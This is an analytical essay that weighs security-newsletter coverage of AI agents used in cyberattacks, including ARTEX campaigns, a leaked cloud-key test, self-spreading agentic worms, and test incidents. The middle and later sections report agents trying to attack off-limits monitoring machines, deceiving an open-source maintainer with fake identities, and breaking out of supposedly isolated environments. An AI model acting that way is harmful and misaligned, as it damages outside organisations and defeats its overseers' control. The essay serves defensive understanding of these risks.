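On 24 September 2026, Gibler led issue #347 with "AI Agents Hacking Companies for $25". In the subtitle, Gibler (2026) described a threat actor "using open source harnesses to hack companies". (A harness is also called scaffolding.) Judging by the date and subject, he was probably referring to an investigation by the firm Gambit Security. On 23 September, Ahmed (2026), in *Open-Source AI Agents Breach 27 Companies, Steal 600,000 Credit Card Records*, reported Gambit's finding that the agents also installed payment skimmers, which copy customers' card details, on the retail sites they broke into.

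If this is the same case, the title refers to completed crimes with many victims. The $25 is presumably what the attacker spent on running the agents. A low price makes small companies worth attacking, including ones a skilled criminal would once have ignored.

Seven weeks later, Gibler led #354 with "ARTEX & Agentic Hacking in the Wild", playfully subtitled "ARTEX be hacking errybody up in here". Security people use "in the wild" for attacks on real targets, so here he did label the activity as actual.

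ARTEX is an open-source penetration testing system released in July 2026. Vehent (2026) explains in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* that ARTEX contains no model of its own and runs whichever one the user connects. Its agents can then go from reconnaissance to stealing data with little human involvement. Between late September and early October, seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches. The security company CrowdStrike connected ARTEX to the attacks when it recovered configuration files and session histories from the operators' servers. On 21 October, Microsoft reported that a hacking group aligned with the Chinese state had used ARTEX to compromise a ConnectWise application shared by many customers.

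This is strong evidence of agentic use. CrowdStrike had records from the attackers' side and doesn't depend on a model provider to tell it what happened, whereas GTIG had to infer AI's role in the May zero-day largely from the exploit's code.

The scale is less certain. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counted 2,557 systems that had hosted the tool, of which 1,608 were live and publicly accessible. These are installations rather than attacks. Some may belong to legitimate testers, and one criminal can run several. But the FBI evidently considered the problem serious enough to issue a warning on 13 November, the day after #354. Reed's *SecBlog Weekly 012* (2026) reports that, according to the FBI, various malicious actors had used ARTEX since at least August, and some had gone from first targeting a victim to privileged access in under three hours.

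ARTEX also shows how much the three labs' misuse reports can miss. Vehent writes that the recent campaigns needed no zero-days and relied on mid-tier open-weight models, which attackers can download and run where no provider can see them. ARTEX can also call Claude and GPT, so Anthropic and OpenAI may see some of its users. However, Reed reports that the FBI found attackers favored Chinese models in their installations, most often DeepSeek's. Someone who relied only on American labs' reports would therefore probably underestimate this kind of attack.

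Gibler was covering real attacks by agents well before he announced his move to OpenAI. In the subtitle of *Unprompted Talk Summaries, AI Bot Hacking GitHub Actions* (tl;dr sec #318), he wrote that a bot "was autonomously hacking" GitHub Actions, a service for automatically building and testing code.

### What experiments can prove

In the leaked-key test from tl;dr sec #331, Adan Alvarez gave Claude Code no guidance specific to Amazon's cloud. The key belonged to an automated build account that could read a file with credentials for a more powerful role. All seven successful runs went through the same six phases.

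Alvarez pointed out that CloudTrail, Amazon's record of activity in a cloud account, takes about five minutes to deliver its logs, so an alert may arrive after the agent has taken the data. He therefore favors decoy credentials and systems that waste an agent's time before it finds anything real. Gibler commented that he "hadn't thought about that as much yet" and called it a great point. He wrote that slow logs "could be a problem" if an attacker can automate everything in a minute or two, and added "Yikes". He doesn't suggest that criminals are already doing this.

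The test shows what the agent can do when given a working key and a route to the data, both of which Alvarez chose. It doesn't show how many real leaked keys offer such a route, or whether criminals would use an agent when an ordinary script might do. Twelve runs are also too few for a precise success rate, since 7 successes are compatible with a true rate from about 30 to 80 percent. The speed is the more useful result, because even an occasional one-minute theft is too fast for a five-minute log.

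The agentic worms in issue #345 of tl;dr sec, *Bug Rumors → Exploits, Version Control DFIR, Agentic Worms*, are further from anything criminals have done. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Gibler summarized Derek James's account of a paper, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, in which researchers built worms that carry an open-weight model and run it on each computer they take over, so the attacker pays nothing for the computing and no AI company can cut the worm off.

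In seven days, the worms infected 61.8 percent, or about 20, of the 33 Linux, Windows and smart-device hosts on a test network. They used models from the previous year. The researchers told them only to copy themselves, without instructions to steal data or avoid detection, but the worms also tried to change their own settings so they could attack monitoring machines that were off limits.

This makes such a worm plausible but doesn't show that anyone has released one. On a real network, administrators might notice and disconnect infected machines within a week, though a criminal would presumably also tell the worm to hide. Gibler put "Agentic Worms" in the issue's title but added no comment to the item, so although he evidently thought the paper was worth reading, we can't tell whether he expects criminals to copy it.

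The same issue includes a summary of a test by the consulting firm Booz Allen, which had 18 American and Chinese models attack a realistic company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both completed the whole attack. According to the summary, the scores reflect "demonstrated behavior, not theoretical skill", which distinguishes commands that a model executed in the test from abilities it might have. The phrase may be Booz Allen's own rather than Gibler's view, since it appears in the summary and not in a comment. Gibler also quoted the firm's forecast that most models would reach this level within six months, again without comment.

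Another link in #345 offers stronger evidence of capability. Arvin Shivram used AI to search Google's infrastructure for flaws and earned $500,000 in bounties, which companies pay for reports of vulnerabilities. Shivram was a researcher seeking bounties, but the systems and their defenses were real.

Gibler made his clearest prediction about a case that involved both a real probe and an experiment. Anil Madhavapeddy had published a proposed fix for a flaw in a web library, and within ten minutes he saw someone probing his server for that flaw. Separately, he tested whether AI could write an attack from a vague description of the bug. Claude Fable refused, but DeepSeek V4 Pro did it in under a minute.

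Gibler called the ten minutes "insane". He said defenders are under pressure because people are finding vulnerabilities faster, fixes still need human work, users install them slowly, and attackers can quickly turn a fix or even a hint into an exploit. He said the problem "may hit hard over the next few months".

The probes and the AI-written exploit were both real, but the same person didn't necessarily use AI for both. A response within ten minutes suggests that someone had automated the search for new fixes, and a model would be a natural way to do that. Still, Madhavapeddy's experiment shows only that a model could have written the probes. The summary goes further and states that the average time to exploit a flaw is now negative, meaning that attacks come before fixes. One library can't establish an average, but Gibler's concern doesn't depend on it, because attackers benefit from faster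 exploits whenever users are slow to update.

### Accidents during tests

In the incidents covered in tl;dr sec #340, AI agents harmed or tried to harm real outsiders, although no user had asked them to. British government testers had given the agents internet access and switched off their safety filters. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, about 8 percent. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to win over its maintainer.

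Gibler began his comment with "Hol-y cow". He said his "might not be the right take", but he found this more worrying than an agent that is told to find zero-days and then finds extra ones to complete its task. The deception of a person apparently troubled him more than the technical ability did. He hoped that even models with strong hacking skills "would not be inclined to bully humans".

His comparison of Anthropic's model with OpenAI's, "17 actions vs 2", is less informative than it seems. He doesn't report how many of the 122 runs used each model, so readers can't calculate a rate for either. The 19 actions also occurred in only 10 runs, so some runs included several, and a single persistent agent could account for much of the difference. The models may well differ, but a fair comparison needs the number of runs each model took part in and how many of those runs were affected.

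Anthropic's three break-ins happened during its own hacking exercises, in environments that were supposed to be isolated. One model got into a company's database. Another published a malicious package that 15 real systems downloaded. A third scanned 9,000 targets and then compromised an application. Gibler remarked on the delay in disclosure but also praised the companies for sharing their findings, writing that "we're all learning and advancing together".

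Gibler reasonably points out the delay, because the affected organizations had an interest in hearing quickly. But the three to four months run from the earliest incidents to publication, and for part of that time Anthropic may not have known what its models had done. Gibler also suggests that OpenAI's disclosure led to the discovery, but he signals with "I wonder" that this is a guess.

These incidents were real break-ins at outside organizations, not hypothetical attacks. But they don't belong in a count of AI-enabled crimes, and they don't show how often criminals use models. In one respect they are better evidence of capability than Alvarez's experiment, since nobody had prepared the victims' systems for the agents to attack. The 8 percent rate comes from hacking exercises with the safety filters off, so it can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary use.

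### Gibler's general views

In issues #331, #332, #340 and #345, Gibler does not explicitly say whether people exaggerate AI-enabled attacks, or how actual attacks compare with theoretical ones. He comes closest to criticizing hype in #332, where he says that labs oversell the model and security vendors oversell the scaffolding, when both matter and so does the budget. He adds that a better model can produce the same results with less scaffolding, but that improving both works best.

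He wrote this about finding vulnerabilities, so applying it to attackers is an inference. It fits the ARTEX campaigns quite well, because their operators could break into banks using capable scaffolding and models that were far from the best. It also suggests that the newest model's abilities are a poor guide to what criminals can do, because they can make up for a weaker model with better software or more attempts.

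Gibler ended the same comment by writing that the matter, like most things in security, comes down to "how much risk reduction are you getting at what price?" By that principle, whether an attack is actual or hypothetical is less decisive for a defender. Decoy credentials cost little, for example, so a company could sensibly plant some based on Alvarez's experiment alone. Replacing its whole logging system would be harder to justify without evidence that criminals actually steal data within a minute. Gibler did not draw this conclusion himself, but it follows fairly directly from his principle.

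Whether a capability leads to attacks also depends on motive. In tl;dr sec #331, Gibler commented on a $3,000 reward for a researcher who had found a way to run code in every logged-in user's session at Zapier, a company that connects web services. He said he was sometimes surprised that more security researchers don't turn to crime, though he added that he wasn't encouraging it. His point was about small rewards for serious flaws, and he didn't mention AI, but it also helps explain why an attack may go no further than a demonstration, since many people who can carry out an attack don't want to.

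His outlook seems to depend on the time span. In June, when he announced his new job at OpenAI in #332, he was optimistic that the security community could "meaningfully raise the world's security bar over the next few years". He has long argued for software designed to rule out whole classes of flaws, and wrote that working there made this feel achievable. In September, he described the present as "tough times". These views are compatible because redesigning software takes years, while attackers can exploit slow updates today. But he expressed the optimistic view while explaining why he joined a company that sells AI.

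Between mid-September and mid-November, Gibler put real attackers' use of AI in the titles of #346, #347 and #354, which also suggests that he regards agent-run attacks as already happening. He doesn't necessarily give them priority over experiments, though. Just before those issues, he led #344 with a warning that virtual machines won't contain agents with hacking skills, based on a model that found zero-days to escape from one.
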